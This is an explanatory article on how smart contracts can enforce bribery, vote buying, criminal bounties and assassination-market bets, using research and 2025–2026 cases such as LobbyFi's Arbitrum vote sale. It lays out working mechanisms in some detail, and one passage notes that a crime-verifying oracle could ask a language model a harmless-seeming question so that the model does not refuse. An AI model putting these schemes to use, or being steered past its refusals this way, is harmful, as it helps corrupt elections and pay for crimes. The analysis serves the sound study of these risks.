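# Smart contracts that enforce bribery, vote-buying and other harmful commitments

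## How a program can make a promise credible

A blockchain is a record of transactions copied across many computers so that none of them can rewrite it alone. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them by fixed rules that no single party can change. Strangers use smart contracts to lend, trade and bet because they can rely on the program to pay out without having to trust each other. Vote buyers, extortionists and price-fixers could do the same. Their deals have always been hard to enforce, since the parties cannot go to court and have good reason to distrust each other. Researchers in cryptography and economics have studied how much of that difficulty smart contracts remove. Their work is also relevant to how AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks such as purchases on their own, will deal with one another, since these agents can use smart contracts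 too.

### Why promises and threats fail

An ordinary bought vote shows the difficulty. Suppose a buyer offers a voter $20 for a vote worth $50 to the buyer, and voting against their own preference costs the voter the equivalent of $5. Each must act without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the results for these invented figures, with the buyer's gain first in each cell and the voter's second.

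| | Voter votes as asked | Voter votes as they please |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | 30, 15 | −20, 20 |
| Buyer keeps the money | 50, −5 | 0, 0 |

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. The only one here is the bottom right cell, where no deal takes place. A voter who expects the money does better to take it and vote freely (20 against 15), and a buyer who expects the vote does better to keep the money (50 against 30). Yet both would prefer the completed deal, worth 30 to the buyer and 15 to the voter, to no deal. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Talking it over does not help, because neither side is missing any information. Taking turns does not help either, because whoever goes second already has the money or the vote and has no further reason to keep their side of the deal.

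Threats have the same weakness. Suppose that before a vote by show of hands, a factory owner threatens to dismiss any worker who votes the wrong way. Replacing a worker would cost the owner money, so once the hands have gone up, dismissing anyone is a pure loss. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observed that someone who makes such a threat has no incentive to carry it out, either before the event or after. An empty threat can still be part of an equilibrium, because workers who believe it obey and the owner never has to act. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explained in *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the ordinary definition of equilibrium applies only to players' choices along the course the game actually takes. The economist Reinhard Selten's stricter test, subgame perfection, also covers what players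 would do at points the game never reaches, and the owner's threat fails that test.

A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others have reason to believe, because breaking it is impossible or would leave the person who made it worse off. Schelling showed that people can create one by giving up some of their own freedom. In one example, a buyer wants to pay only $16,000 for a house, but the seller knows it is worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person and will forfeit $5,000 by paying more than $16,000. Buying at $19,000 would then leave the buyer $4,000 worse off than walking away. A seller who sees the bet has to choose between selling for $16,000 and not selling to this buyer.

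To buy a vote, the buyer's commitment must be conditional. A buyer who must pay whatever happens just moves the game to the top right cell, whereas one who must pay if and only if the voter complies leaves the voter a choice between 15 and 0. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that a conditional commitment by one player is enough to solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, while an unconditional one is not. It adds that one person acting alone usually has more trouble setting up a conditional commitment, probably because the person must be bound to act differently in different circumstances. Programs can help with this because they are good at following rules of that kind.

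### Law, reputation and escrow

Contract law is the most familiar way to make a promise credible. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges, and Schelling pointed out that a company no court could reach would struggle to borrow. Reputation can also make a promise credible when people expect to deal again and the future business is worth more than cheating today. People can create repeated dealings by splitting one exchange into several. If two donors each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does, each may hold back for fear that the other will. If they split the gift into small instalments, neither ever risks more than one instalment.

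In escrow, a third person holds the payment and releases it when the agreed act has happened. The arrangement depends on that person keeping to the terms. Schelling saw the same weakness in a house buyer's bet that he won't pay more than a set price. The seller can find the person who took the bet and offer them a modest sum to call it off.

Courts and reputation do little to enforce corrupt deals. Hwang and Lim explain in *Corruption in Arbitration* that where the law follows the clean-hands principle, which bars claims tainted by the claimant's own wrongdoing, an intermediary who has corruptly procured a benefit cannot recover the commission from an equally corrupt client. Reputation is also hard to use, because nobody can openly advertise a record of keeping corrupt promises. Lambsdorff and Teksoz (2002), in *Corrupt Relational Contracting*, argued that corrupt partners therefore rely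 on lawful relationships they already have, such as long-standing business ties or shared party membership. In one of their cases, prosecutors accused a former member of the German parliament of steering a non-profit company's building work to an acquaintance's firm, with inflated invoices to hide the kickbacks. Regular business of this kind gives each side something to lose by cheating.

*Making corrupt deals* (Lambsdorff, 2009) quotes a 1985 newspaper horoscope from New Delhi: "If paying a bribe to anyone, see that the job is done." Lambsdorff asks how to make such deals harder, whereas a smart contract can make them easier.

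### Deposit, condition, proof, payment

Each account on a blockchain has a private key, a long secret number that the owner uses to sign instructions. Anyone can check the signature against a matching public key without learning the private key, and the network carries out valid instructions that have been signed this way. Whoever has the private key can therefore spend the account's money and cast any votes that go with it.

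Those votes often take place in a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group whose money and rules are held in smart contracts and whose members make decisions by voting. Members typically have one vote for each token (a unit of the group's digital currency) in their account, and the blockchain shows how each account voted.

Suppose someone wants to buy votes in a group that votes on a blockchain. The buyer deposits money in a program and can then withdraw it only as the program's rules allow. The rules state the condition for payment, such as a vote for a certain proposal, along with the price and a deadline. Before doing anything, a voter can read the rules and see that the money is there. After voting closes, the program checks the votes on the blockchain, automatically pays the voters who met the condition, and returns any unearned money to the buyer.

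The contract stops the buyer from keeping the money after the voter has complied, and stops the voter from collecting without complying. This removes two cells from the table, leaving only the completed deal and no deal. Both sides prefer the completed deal.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes one AI agent that commits to pay another by putting a smart contract on a blockchain, where the second agent can verify it. Two humans would do the same, so Chan, Wei and colleagues think the core technology needs no special changes for AI agents.

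### What the machine has to see, hold and survive

A machine can enforce a deal only if it can observe the act in question, it holds something of value, and neither party can stop it. Observing the act is usually the hardest part. A smart contract can read only its own blockchain, so outside facts have to reach it through an oracle, a service that reports them. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agreement about the physical condition of a building, where a smart contract is useless without a reliable digital source for that fact. An oracle also reintroduces a third party whom somebody might deceive or bribe.

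A program can enforce a promise only by paying out or withholding what it already holds. It cannot make anyone repair a roof or raise a hand at a meeting, so the deposit has to be large enough to outweigh what someone could gain by cheating.

Many simpler devices fail the last requirement. Someone might alter an AI agent's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it is sure to keep a promise, but Chan and colleagues point out that a user who regretted the promise could shut the agent down. A program on a blockchain can't be shut down this way, because many independent computers run it and its author has no special power over it unless the code grants some. There is also no third party whom Schelling's house seller could pay to release the buyer from the commitment.

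But blockchains are public, so parties who want secrecy as well as enforcement can use a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave. This is a sealed part of a processor whose code and data the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. An enclave can store a private key and use it only as its program permits. Through remote attestation, the hardware signs a proof that a particular program is running inside, so a person elsewhere can check which program it is before trusting it with money. The blog post *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (Daian, Kell, Miers and Juels, Hacking Distributed, 2018) proposed enclaves, with Intel's SGX as the example, as the basis for hidden vote-buying cartels called "Dark DAOs". The guarantee depends on the seal and on the chip's maker, who could collude with one side. Attackers can sometimes get around the seal through side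 channels, which are clues such as timing that leak out while the processor works.

### The three obstacles to buying a vote

The same post gives three reasons why markets in votes usually break down. Vote buying is a crime. The secret ballot hides whether a voter complied, so a seller can take the payment and still vote as they like. And a voter who does comply has no guarantee that the buyer will pay. Hacking Distributed concluded that on blockchains "No such obstacles arise". That is right about the guarantee of payment, but too strong about the law and the secret ballot.

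The voter no longer risks going unpaid, because the buyer puts the money in the program before the voter acts and cannot take it back once the voter has met the condition.

Secrecy is different, because the public record of votes removes it and a smart contract merely uses that record. When people vote on paper in a curtained booth, a contract can do little more than the buyer to check a vote, since no oracle has a vote to report. Schelling called the mandatory secret ballot a nuisance to voters who would like to sell their votes and a protection to those who fear coercion. He also noted that buyers usually get around it by paying if their side wins, however the individual voted. A program could easily automate that bargain, since election results are public. But a single vote seldom decides an election, so a voter offered those terms can expect nearly the same reward for voting the other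 way. The buyer does not need this workaround in a DAO whose votes anyone can look up.

A smart contract doesn't change the criminal law. Under the U.S. Code's section on *Expenditures to influence voting* (2023), both the person who pays for a vote and the person who accepts the money face up to a year in prison, or two if the violation was willful. Hacking Distributed claims only that pseudonyms and tangled jurisdictions provide "(some) cover against prosecution". The legal risk may be lower when token holders vote on a software change, since such a poll is very different from the elections with candidates that the statute mentions. An illegal deal normally exposes the parties to punishment and prevents them from going to court if one cheats the other. The program enforces the deal without a court, so it removes the second problem even if the parties can still be punished.

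### Bribes, threats and collusion

The mechanism works the same way for a bought vote as for an honest sale. The payoff table includes only the voter and the buyer, not the other people who must live with the result. A harmful commitment is an enforceable promise or threat that makes an outsider or one of the parties worse off, either when it is fulfilled or merely by existing. Bribes, threats and collusive agreements all fit that definition, but they differ in who consents and who bears the loss.

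Both the payer and the recipient of a bribe consent to it and expect to gain. The bribe harms people outside the deal, such as other voters or an employer whose trust the recipient betrays. What researchers call criminal smart contracts pay for a crime once there is proof that it was committed. Both parties to these contracts also consent and expect to gain, while the victim of the crime is outside the deal.

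Only one party to a threat is willing. Dafoe and colleagues define coercion as an effort to get something from another through threats or the use of force. A target who gives in loses something even though the threat is never carried out, so a commitment can do harm just by existing. A threat that fails may be worse. Schelling observed that both sides then have an interest in undoing the commitment, since carrying it out would hurt them both for nothing. Two people can look for a way to back out, but a program without a rule for cancelling will carry out the threat anyway.

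Collusion resembles bribery in that everyone inside the agreement consents. The members exchange restraint, as when bidders at an auction agree not to outbid each other and the seller gets less. Dafoe and colleagues treat this as a danger of cooperation itself, because the skills that help a group keep its agreements work equally well when the agreement is against everybody else. They argue that the ability to make commitments can similarly aid coercion, since it makes both promises and threats more credible.

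Actual schemes can combine these forms. A cartel may use threats to discipline its own members. A bribe can also hurt the people who take it, even though they agree to it. Hacking Distributed noted that small token holders who believe their votes do not matter are likely to accept payment because they see no downside. Each may be right about their own vote, but if most of them accept, the buyer can gain control of a treasury worth far more to them than all the bribes combined.

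## Contracts that pay for a crime on proof

Juels, Kosba and Shi (2016) made the first systematic study of criminal smart contracts in *The Ring of Gyges*. They asked whether a client and a criminal who never meet, and who would each cheat the other given the chance, could still do business through a program.

In the lecture *The Jekyll and Hyde of Smart Contracts*, Juels (2018) gave two examples of how trust between criminals can fail. The administrator of DarkMarket, a large cybercrime website, was an FBI agent. Ross Ulbricht, who ran the online drug market Silk Road, solicited six murders for hire, including one from undercover agents, who staged the killing.

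Juels, Kosba and Shi wanted contracts to be "commission-fair", meaning that either the crime happens and the perpetrator receives the agreed payment, or neither happens. A contract that simply pays whoever supplies proof often fails this standard, because people can supply valid proof without delivering what the client wanted.

### Secrets and stolen keys

Suppose someone has a copy of an unreleased film and wants the public to pay for its release. Donors want to know that the seller has the film before they pay, and the seller wants the money before releasing it. *The ring of Gyges* (2017), a blog post summarising the paper of the same title, describes a solution. The seller cuts the film into segments and encrypts each one with its own key, derived from a single master key. The seller then gives the contract a cryptographic commitment to the master key, which hides the key but prevents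 the seller from changing it later. The contract picks some segments at random, and the seller must reveal their keys and prove that they come from the committed master key. Anyone can watch these segments and pledge money. To collect the money, the seller must reveal the master key, which unlocks the whole film. If the seller doesn't reveal it before a deadline, the donors can take their money back.

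The contract checks only that the keys match the commitment, so people have to judge from the sample whether the film is genuine. The deadline stops the seller from collecting after the film has come out in cinemas and the copy has lost its value. Random sampling usually catches a seller who has padded the file with a lot of junk, but it usually misses a single crucial scene that the seller has held back. If a tenth of a very long file is junk, a sample of 20 segments will miss all of it about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power of 20). If one segment in 100 is junk, the same sample will miss it 80% of the time.

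Public leaks also give everyone a reason to let others pay, because once the master key is out, people who paid nothing can watch the film too. Wang, Bracciali and colleagues (2019) raised this objection in *Randomness Invalidates Criminal Smart Contracts* and simulated a version of the contract with uncertain donations and sellers who sometimes cheat. The probability that the leak succeeded was at most 25%, while the probability that the seller failed to leak the secret reached more than 65%. These figures depend on assumptions about donors and sellers, not on observed leaks. The model also lets only donors watch the film, which removes the free-riding that prompted the objection. The problem does not arise with a single buyer, and Juels and colleagues designed a private version in which only that buyer can read the master key.

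Their second case is a reward for stealing a private key from a certificate authority, an organisation whose digital signature vouches for the identity of websites. The contract needs no oracle to check a claim, because it can calculate whether the private key matches the authority's public key.

In the simplest version, both the authority and the client can cheat. The authority could revoke its own key, making it useless, and then submit it to collect the reward. Juels and colleagues therefore made the reward depend on how long the key stays valid, and let the contract accept evidence of a revocation at any time. According to the blog post *The ring of Gyges*, this repair may be incomplete, because an authority that revokes its key and claims immediately may collect before anyone reports the revocation. The client could read the thief's key as it travels across the network and get another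 claim in first. To prevent this, Juels and colleagues split the claim into two steps. The thief first submits a commitment, and reveals the key only after the contract has recorded it.

### Calling cards

For a physical crime, the contract must verify that the crime happened and that the person claiming the reward committed it. An oracle that relays news reports can help confirm the crime. To link the claimant to it, Juels and colleagues adapted the calling card, a distinctive object that some criminals leave at the scene. Their version is a detail of the crime, such as its time and place, that the perpetrator fixes in advance. Juels said in the lecture that the detail must be hard to guess beforehand and that the media must report it.

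*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that combines AI with blockchains, illustrates the method with an invented plot to vandalise the Washington Monument. Before attaching a giant red balloon to the monument, the vandal sends the contract a cryptographic commitment to the words "red balloon". Once the balloon is in the news, the vandal opens the commitment. The contract checks the words against the reports and pays if they match, since presumably nobody else could have known them in advance.

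The contract pays only if the press reports the right detail. If nobody discovers the crime, or the police withhold that detail, the perpetrator gets nothing. Sending the contract a photograph would not solve this, because the contract cannot distinguish a real scene from a staged one.

False reports can make a contract pay for a crime that never happened. Allen and colleagues explain that an oracle can guarantee that information came from a particular website, but not that the information is correct. The trick that undercover agents played on Ulbricht could therefore also work on a contract. If the police staged a killing and newspapers reported it, an officer who had committed to the details beforehand could collect the reward.

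A bounty that anyone may claim also attracts people who guess. If the date were the only detail, a stranger could file a claim for every day of the coming year and be sure that one was right. Adding details makes guessing harder but also makes news reports more likely to omit one. If the press mentions each detail 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three details in a set of three will appear only about half the time.

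Juels and colleagues were most confident about the contracts that don't need data feeds about outside events. Brave New Coin's *Bitcoin and Criminal Smart Contracts* quotes their assessment from an early version of the paper. The leak contract could already run efficiently in Serpent, a programming language for the Ethereum blockchain. The key-theft contract needed a modest addition to Ethereum so that it could check SNARKs, short proofs that a calculation was done correctly. Their experiments suggested that this was "well within reach". Calling-card contracts would have to wait for a rich enough supply of data feeds.

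AI has since made it easier to check whether a news story describes a certain crime, which is hard for an ordinary program. Allen and colleagues suggest that an oracle could ask a large language model. The model might refuse to help with a crime, but a question such as whether an article mentions a red balloon looks harmless on its own. They therefore suggest also showing the model the contract's code, though someone could set up an oracle without such safeguards. Even if the model interprets a news story correctly, the story may be false.

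### Bets that work as bounties

In a prediction market, people bet on future events, often by trading shares that pay $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If the shares cost 5 cents, someone who buys 100,000 of them for $5,000 and then makes the event happen gains $95,000 from those who bet against it. CoinDesk's *The First Augur Assassination Markets Have Arrived* explains how this could pay for a murder. A person who wants a public figure dead places a large bet that the figure will survive, and the killer takes the other side.

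Such a market doesn't require a calling card, because it pays everyone who bet correctly, whoever caused the event. This makes it a wasteful way to hire a killer, since some of the money may go to bettors who had no part in the killing. But it also helps hide the client's intent, because a large bet on someone's survival can look innocent.

The idea goes back to Jim Bell's essay *Assassination Politics*. Within two weeks of the 2018 launch of Augur, a betting system built from smart contracts on Ethereum, users had opened markets on the deaths of well-known politicians, entrepreneurs and celebrities, and some of these markets specified killing. Augur's developers then gave up their ability to shut the system down. Most of the death markets that Vice found had few or no bets, but one on Donald Trump's death had dozens of trades. Augur relied on users to report each result, and they could declare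 a market invalid. Bell wrote in an email to Juels, Kosba and Shi that he thought Augur's practices at the time made assassinations unlikely.

Banning bets on death would not remove the incentive entirely, because other bets can depend on the same event. When rumours about Trump's health spread in 2025, the newsletter writer Molly White looked at a market on the betting site Kalshi about whether JD Vance would stop being vice president that year. It would also have paid out if Vance had become president, and its odds rose from about 6% to more than 15%.

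In the best-documented case of pressure from bettors, they wanted to change a report rather than the event itself. On March 10, 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh. Fabian (2026) recounts in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill me* that people had staked more than $14 million on the betting site Polymarket on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Under the rules, an intercepted missile did not count, so those who had bet against a strike wanted the report to say that only debris had fallen.

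Someone circulated a forged email in which Fabian agreed to the correction. A bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to make the correction. An anonymous sender who stood to lose $900,000 threatened to spend at least as much to "finish" him, and also offered him money to end the matter. The Washington Post reviewed one of the threatening messages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026). Fabian went to the police and left the report as it was. Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved.

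Instruments may be easier to corrupt than journalists. Polymarket reportedly settled bets on the temperature in Paris using a single sensor near Charles de Gaulle airport. Euronews (2026) reported that on April 6, 2026, the sensor's reading jumped by 4°C in twelve minutes while other sources showed different figures, and that one user made almost €30,000. Something similar happened on another day that month. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), betting on each day was more than double the usual volume, and the French weather service complained to the police of tampering. Investigators suspected interference but had not established it when these reports appeared.

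Nobody needed to offer a bounty in either case, because the bettors already had money at stake. Both cases are still relevant to calling-card contracts, because when a payment depends on a report, it may be easier to bribe or threaten the reporter, or warm up a thermometer, than to bring about the event.

### Ten years without a confirmed case

Researchers have not reported any confirmed use of the criminal smart contracts that Juels, Kosba and Shi predicted. In August 2026 Allen and colleagues still discussed such contracts under the heading "Future Risk" and gave invented examples. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino and Juels, 2025) likewise treats bounties posted by AI agents as a hypothetical danger. Some contracts may have escaped notice, especially if nobody claimed the reward.

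Criminals do use smart contracts for simpler schemes. *The Art of The Scam* (2019) describes a search of more than two million contracts for "honeypots", which appear to contain a mistake that lets a visitor take their money but actually trap whatever the visitor pays in. The search identified 690 honeypots, with 240 victims and profits of more than $90,000. It was not designed to find bounties, so it is weak evidence of how rare they are. But the honeypots suggest why criminals might not bother with bounties. A honeypot needs a victim but no accomplice, and the same is true of much ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay, so these schemes avoid the problem of trust between criminals that commission-fair exchange solves.

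Unreliable oracles may explain the absence of calling-card contracts, but contracts that pay for leaks or stolen keys hardly depend on oracles. Publicity probably helps explain the absence of contracts for stolen keys, since a public reward warns the owner, who can replace the key before anyone steals it. The risk of getting caught may also matter. Marino and Juels point out that public transaction records can expose people, as can the exchanges where they turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Some issuers of digital currency can also freeze funds. One person who set up a death market on Augur had paid for it from an account at a large exchange, and a source told CoinDesk that the authorities could almost certainly identify that person.

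Juels and colleagues also proposed letting an authority or a group of participants remove a dangerous contract from the blockchain without identifying the people behind it. The blog post *The ring of Gyges* questioned whether users would accept this safeguard, since it would let someone break a promise that a contract had made credible. Better policing of oracles would not stop contracts that buy votes in a DAO either, because they need no oracle.

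## Open vote buying by smart contract

A contract that buys votes can cast the vote itself, so it does not have to check how the seller voted. Hacking Distributed demonstrated this in 2018 with a working contract aimed at CarbonVote, a website where holders of ether, Ethereum's currency, voted on disputed changes to the network. CarbonVote had one address for yes and another for no. Holders voted by sending a payment from their account to one of these addresses, and the site counted all the ether in that account toward that side.

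To sell a vote, a holder deposits ether in the contract and receives one VOTECOIN token for each ether. Just before the vote ends, the contract votes yes with all the ether it holds. Afterwards, anyone with a VOTECOIN can exchange it for one ether. The bribes come from a separate pool that anyone can pay into, so several buyers can share the cost without trusting each other. The contract can pay sellers in instalments or as soon as they lock up their ether, since their votes are certain from then on.

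### One seller's sums

Suppose the pool pays 0.5% of the value people lock up for a two-week vote. A holder who locks up 10 ether worth $2,000 each receives $100. Lending the ether at 3% a year would have earned about $23 in that time, so the holder earns about $77 more by selling the vote.

Suppose the holder opposes the proposal and expects it to cut the price of ether by 1%, a loss of $200. If bought votes carry the proposal, the holder ends up $123 worse off than if nobody had sold. But refusing the bribe prevents the $200 loss only if these 10 ether decide the result. If the chance of that is one in 10,000, keeping the vote is worth 2 cents, so selling is still the better choice.

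At the same rate, a buyer can control the votes of 10,000 ether for $100,000. Buying that much ether would cost $20 million, and the buyer would then lose money if its price fell.

The claim token makes selling more convenient. A holder who wants to exit early can sell the 10 VOTECOIN for, say, 9.98 ether to someone who doesn't care about the vote and is willing to wait. The holder gives up $40 of the bribe but gets the money immediately, and the buyer takes on the risk of a fall in price. The original ether stays in the contract and still counts as a yes vote. If the pool pays its instalments to whoever owns the claim tokens, people can also trade them to speculate on whether the vote buying will succeed.

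### Changing a vote and checking it

CarbonVote counted only an account's latest vote. A seller who kept control of the account could take the bribe, vote yes, and switch to no just before the close. Locking up the ether prevents this. Hacking Distributed also suggested payments that grow over time, or a bonus at the end, so that sellers lose money by backing out. If votes were final, the buyer could pay as soon as each vote appeared. Letting voters change their votes therefore makes buying harder, but it doesn't stop a buyer who can see the change.

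CarbonVote also published a full list of votes, so a buyer could let sellers keep their ether and pay them only after using an oracle to look up each account in the final count. But anyone can probably use the public records to work out afterwards how many votes a contract bought, and people who want to protect the network might block its transactions. Hidden vote buying is meant to avoid both problems.

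The locking scheme also depends on who may vote with money held in a contract. CarbonVote let the contract itself vote. In a poll on another Ethereum proposal, EIP-999, a contract's creator could vote with all the money inside it. A buyer could have exploited that rule by paying holders to keep their money in a contract the buyer had created.

### Markets for votes

Vote buying is an established business at Curve, an exchange for digital currencies. Curve gives newly issued tokens to people who deposit money in its trading pools. Holders who have locked up their tokens vote on how to divide the new ones among the pools, and projects that want to attract deposits to a pool pay these holders to vote for it. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites Votium as an active market for votes. Hidden Hand, a market for similar payments, had handled $35 million of them when Colebrander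 and Nave wrote *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance*.

These votes are fairly easy to value. If Curve gave out $1 million of tokens in a week, 1% of the votes would send $10,000 of them to the chosen pool. In a yes-or-no vote, 1% of the votes matters only if it changes the result.

LobbyFi sells votes on DAO proposals and in DAO elections. Token holders delegate their votes to LobbyFi in return for a share of the income, and can withdraw their delegation at any time. LobbyFi sells the combined votes as a single block, one proposal at a time. A customer can buy the block at a fixed price, or LobbyFi can auction it. In an auction, supporters and opponents each pool their bids, and the side that bids more gets the votes. If neither side reaches the minimum price, LobbyFi abstains, though its votes still count towards the minimum turnout.

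LobbyFi's team told Colebrander and Nave that it generally charges 1% of the expected financial gain when a proposal has a clear beneficiary. For other proposals, it tries to charge less than alternatives such as borrowing tokens. The team decides which proposals to list. If it considers a proposal harmful, it can refuse to sell votes on it and vote against it instead. Buyers and sellers therefore have to rely on the team's judgement, whereas nobody has any discretion under the CarbonVote contract.

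### The Arbitrum election of 2025

LobbyFi's best-known sale took place in the DAO that governs Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. The DAO was choosing three members of a committee to oversee OpCo, a new body that would run some of its operations. Arbitrum DAO's *OpCo* lists 12 candidates and a voting period of March 27 to April 3, 2025. Each of Arbitrum's ARB tokens carried one vote.

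A buyer using the name hitmonlee.eth paid LobbyFi 5 ether, about $10,000, for the votes of 19.3 million ARB tokens. According to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*, the tokens were worth more than $6.5 million, so the buyer paid about 0.15% of their value. The votes went to Joseph Schiarizzi, founder of the Open Dollar project, who said he had not asked for them. The reward for serving on the committee was 66 ether, 13 times the price of the votes, according to blocmates' *Arbitrum DAO Governance Faces Scrutiny Following Vote Delegation via LobbyFi* (2025).

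Schiarizzi did not win a seat, although Blocmates reported that the purchase had helped Schiarizzi do so. The official count put Schiarizzi fourth with 26.3 million votes, behind Patrick McCorry with 54.6 million, A.J. Warner with 50.2 million and a candidate called Frisson with 40.7 million. The *Arbitrum Token Flow Report* (2025) names those three as the new members. Without the bought votes, Schiarizzi would have had about 7 million and finished sixth.

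Schiarizzi was 14.4 million votes short of third place. At the price per vote the buyer had already paid, those votes would have cost less than 4 ether, but LobbyFi had sold its whole block. The small supply of votes for sale protected the election, since the price would hardly have deterred anyone.

The DAO had a rule that should have limited a purchase like this. Candidates could give themselves no more than a third of their own votes, and no more than they gave any other candidate. But a candidate could get around the rule by buying votes under a pseudonym. The ballot was also shielded, so nobody could see how anyone had voted until the election closed. One delegate wrote in *DAO Discussion*, a thread on the DAO's forum, that even a buyer who wanted to follow the rule could not have, because LobbyFi offered no way to split its block among three candidates.

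The Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the DAO, had started that thread to ask what to do about vote buying. Many delegates disliked the purchase but opposed a ban, arguing that buyers would find a way around it or make their deals in private. Some wanted to pay token holders for taking part, so they would have less reason to rent out their votes. Others in the thread proposed limiting how many votes one voter could give a single candidate. With a limit of 10 million votes, LobbyFi would have had to give almost half its votes to other candidates.

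The DAO instead dropped its limit on candidates voting for themselves, starting with a trial in July 2025. Entropy's *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO's Procedures* (2025) proposed this change, arguing that vote-buying services made the limit impossible to enforce. The DAO could have kept the limit by cancelling LobbyFi's votes after each shielded election, but Entropy expected this to drive vote buying out of sight. The next revision, *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO Procedures to Become Living Documents*, proposed making shielded ballots optional. A new version of the rules had passed by April 2026, according to Arbitrum DAO's *The ArbitrumDAO's Procedures* (2026).

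LobbyFi has also sold votes in an election for Arbitrum's Security Council, which can make emergency changes to the network. Blockful's *Governance Security* describes that purchase as a stress test and recommends delegating more tokens to active voters to dilute LobbyFi's influence. A reply in the same thread put the price at 1.4 ether.

### Turnout and concentration

People who would not otherwise have voted are likely to sell their votes for the least, since they often have no strong preference to give up. Fábrega and colleagues collected voting records from 34 DAOs and published figures from about 2024 for seven of them. The Nakamoto coefficient in the table is the smallest number of holders who together control a majority. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone holds the same amount to nearly 1 when one holder has almost everything.

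| DAO | Average voter participation | Nakamoto coefficient | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 20.2% | 20 | 0.997 |
| Arbitrum | 19.2% | 24 | 0.995 |
| Gitcoin | 9.9% | 16 | 0.994 |
| Uniswap | 9.6% | 28 | 0.999 |
| Decentraland | 4.6% | 6 | 0.972 |
| Nouns DAO | 3.0% | 35 | 0.779 |
| Aave | 0.7% | 9 | 0.995 |

Low turnout makes it easier to change a result. In an example from the same paper, the owners of half the tokens don't vote, and the smaller holders who do vote favour a proposal by two to one. Large holders with 12.6% of all tokens can then defeat it.

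Someone with no tokens could do much the same by buying votes. If half the tokens vote and split two to one in favor, the proposal leads by about 16.7% of all tokens. The buyer can overturn that lead by buying slightly more than 16.7% from holders who would not have voted. Buying from supporters takes only half as many votes, because each switch removes a yes and adds a no. Idle votes are cheaper overall only if each costs less than half as much as a supporter's vote, which is likely when their owners have no opinion.

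In several of these DAOs, though, a buyer might not need a market. In Decentraland, six holders are enough for a majority, and a buyer could approach them privately.

### How the spread of votes changes the scale of bribery

Counting accounts can make power look more widely spread than it is, since one person may own many accounts and different people may want the same thing. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, proposed a measure called voting-bloc entropy, which groups holders with similar interests and then measures how evenly the groups share the tokens. In the version they used for their proofs, two holders belong to the same bloc if, in every election, they either prefer the same outcome or both barely care. The entropy is

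−log₂(the largest bloc's share of all tokens).

It equals 1 when the largest bloc has half the tokens and 2 when that bloc has a quarter, so a higher number means power is more widely spread.

The first theorem on bribery states that a successful bribe lowers this entropy, because everyone who accepts the bribe then has a reason to want the same outcome. Austgen and colleagues assume that the bribed voters hold a majority of the tokens. Otherwise, a bribe could raise the entropy by splitting a larger bloc.

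Two more theorems connect entropy to the number of votes a briber needs. If the briber belongs to the largest bloc, the bloc's other members already want the same result and will vote for it without payment. Suppose there are 100 tokens and 50 are enough to guarantee the result. A briber whose bloc has 40 tokens must buy 10 more, whereas one whose bloc has 10 must buy 40. A briber therefore has to buy a larger share of the DAO's votes when power is widely spread.

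The theorem about an outside briber has a weaker proof. It divides the number of tokens needed by the size of the largest bloc, which gives the right number of blocs to bribe only if they are all about the same size. Suppose one DAO has three blocs of 30 tokens and one of 10, and another has one bloc of 40 and sixty holders with one token each. For a majority, a briber needs only two blocs in the first DAO, but needs the large bloc and at least ten small holders in the second. Yet the second DAO has the lower entropy, because its largest bloc is bigger. It is still reasonable to think that small blocs force a briber to deal with more people, but the size of the largest bloc alone doesn't determine how many.

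All these results rely on a simplified model in which every vote is yes or no and token holdings don't change. A voter gains as much money from one result as they would lose from the other, so reversing their vote costs twice that amount plus a small premium. In the model, bribes in one election also don't affect prices in the next, and the briber has to control a fixed share of all tokens, often half. In practice, turnout is low and far fewer tokens are usually enough to win.

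Austgen and colleagues argue that many small holders can be cheaper to bribe than a few large ones with the same number of tokens, because large holders are more likely to decide the result. Suppose a proposal would cost a DAO's members $10 million, split in proportion to their tokens. Someone with 30% of the tokens would lose $3 million, and would want a bribe of about that much if their vote were certain to decide the result. If 3,000 people held those tokens equally, each would lose $1,000, but might accept just over $1 if they thought their vote had a one in 1,000 chance of deciding the result. Bribing all of them would then cost about $3,000.

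This argument goes beyond the formal model, which calculates the price of a bribe as if each voter alone decided the result. *DAO Decentralization* is also inconsistent, since it later describes bribery as more expensive when power is widely spread. Both claims can be true if each bribe becomes cheaper but reaching thousands of people becomes harder. A smart contract removes much of that difficulty because it makes the same offer to everyone.

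Fábrega and colleagues see large-scale bribery mainly as a future risk, because a few large holders already control most DAOs and have little need for it. LobbyFi shows that a market can develop before voting power is widely spread. Its customers don't have to find thousands of small sellers, because the platform has already pooled the votes.

### Why quadratic voting can make bribery cheaper

Some groups use quadratic voting to reduce the power of large holders. In the version studied here, a holder's voting weight is the square root of the number of tokens they hold, so 100 tokens give a weight of 10 and one token gives a weight of 1. Austgen and colleagues proved that a briber with a fixed budget can buy a larger share of the vote under this system by paying small holders, if those holders' prices stay the same.

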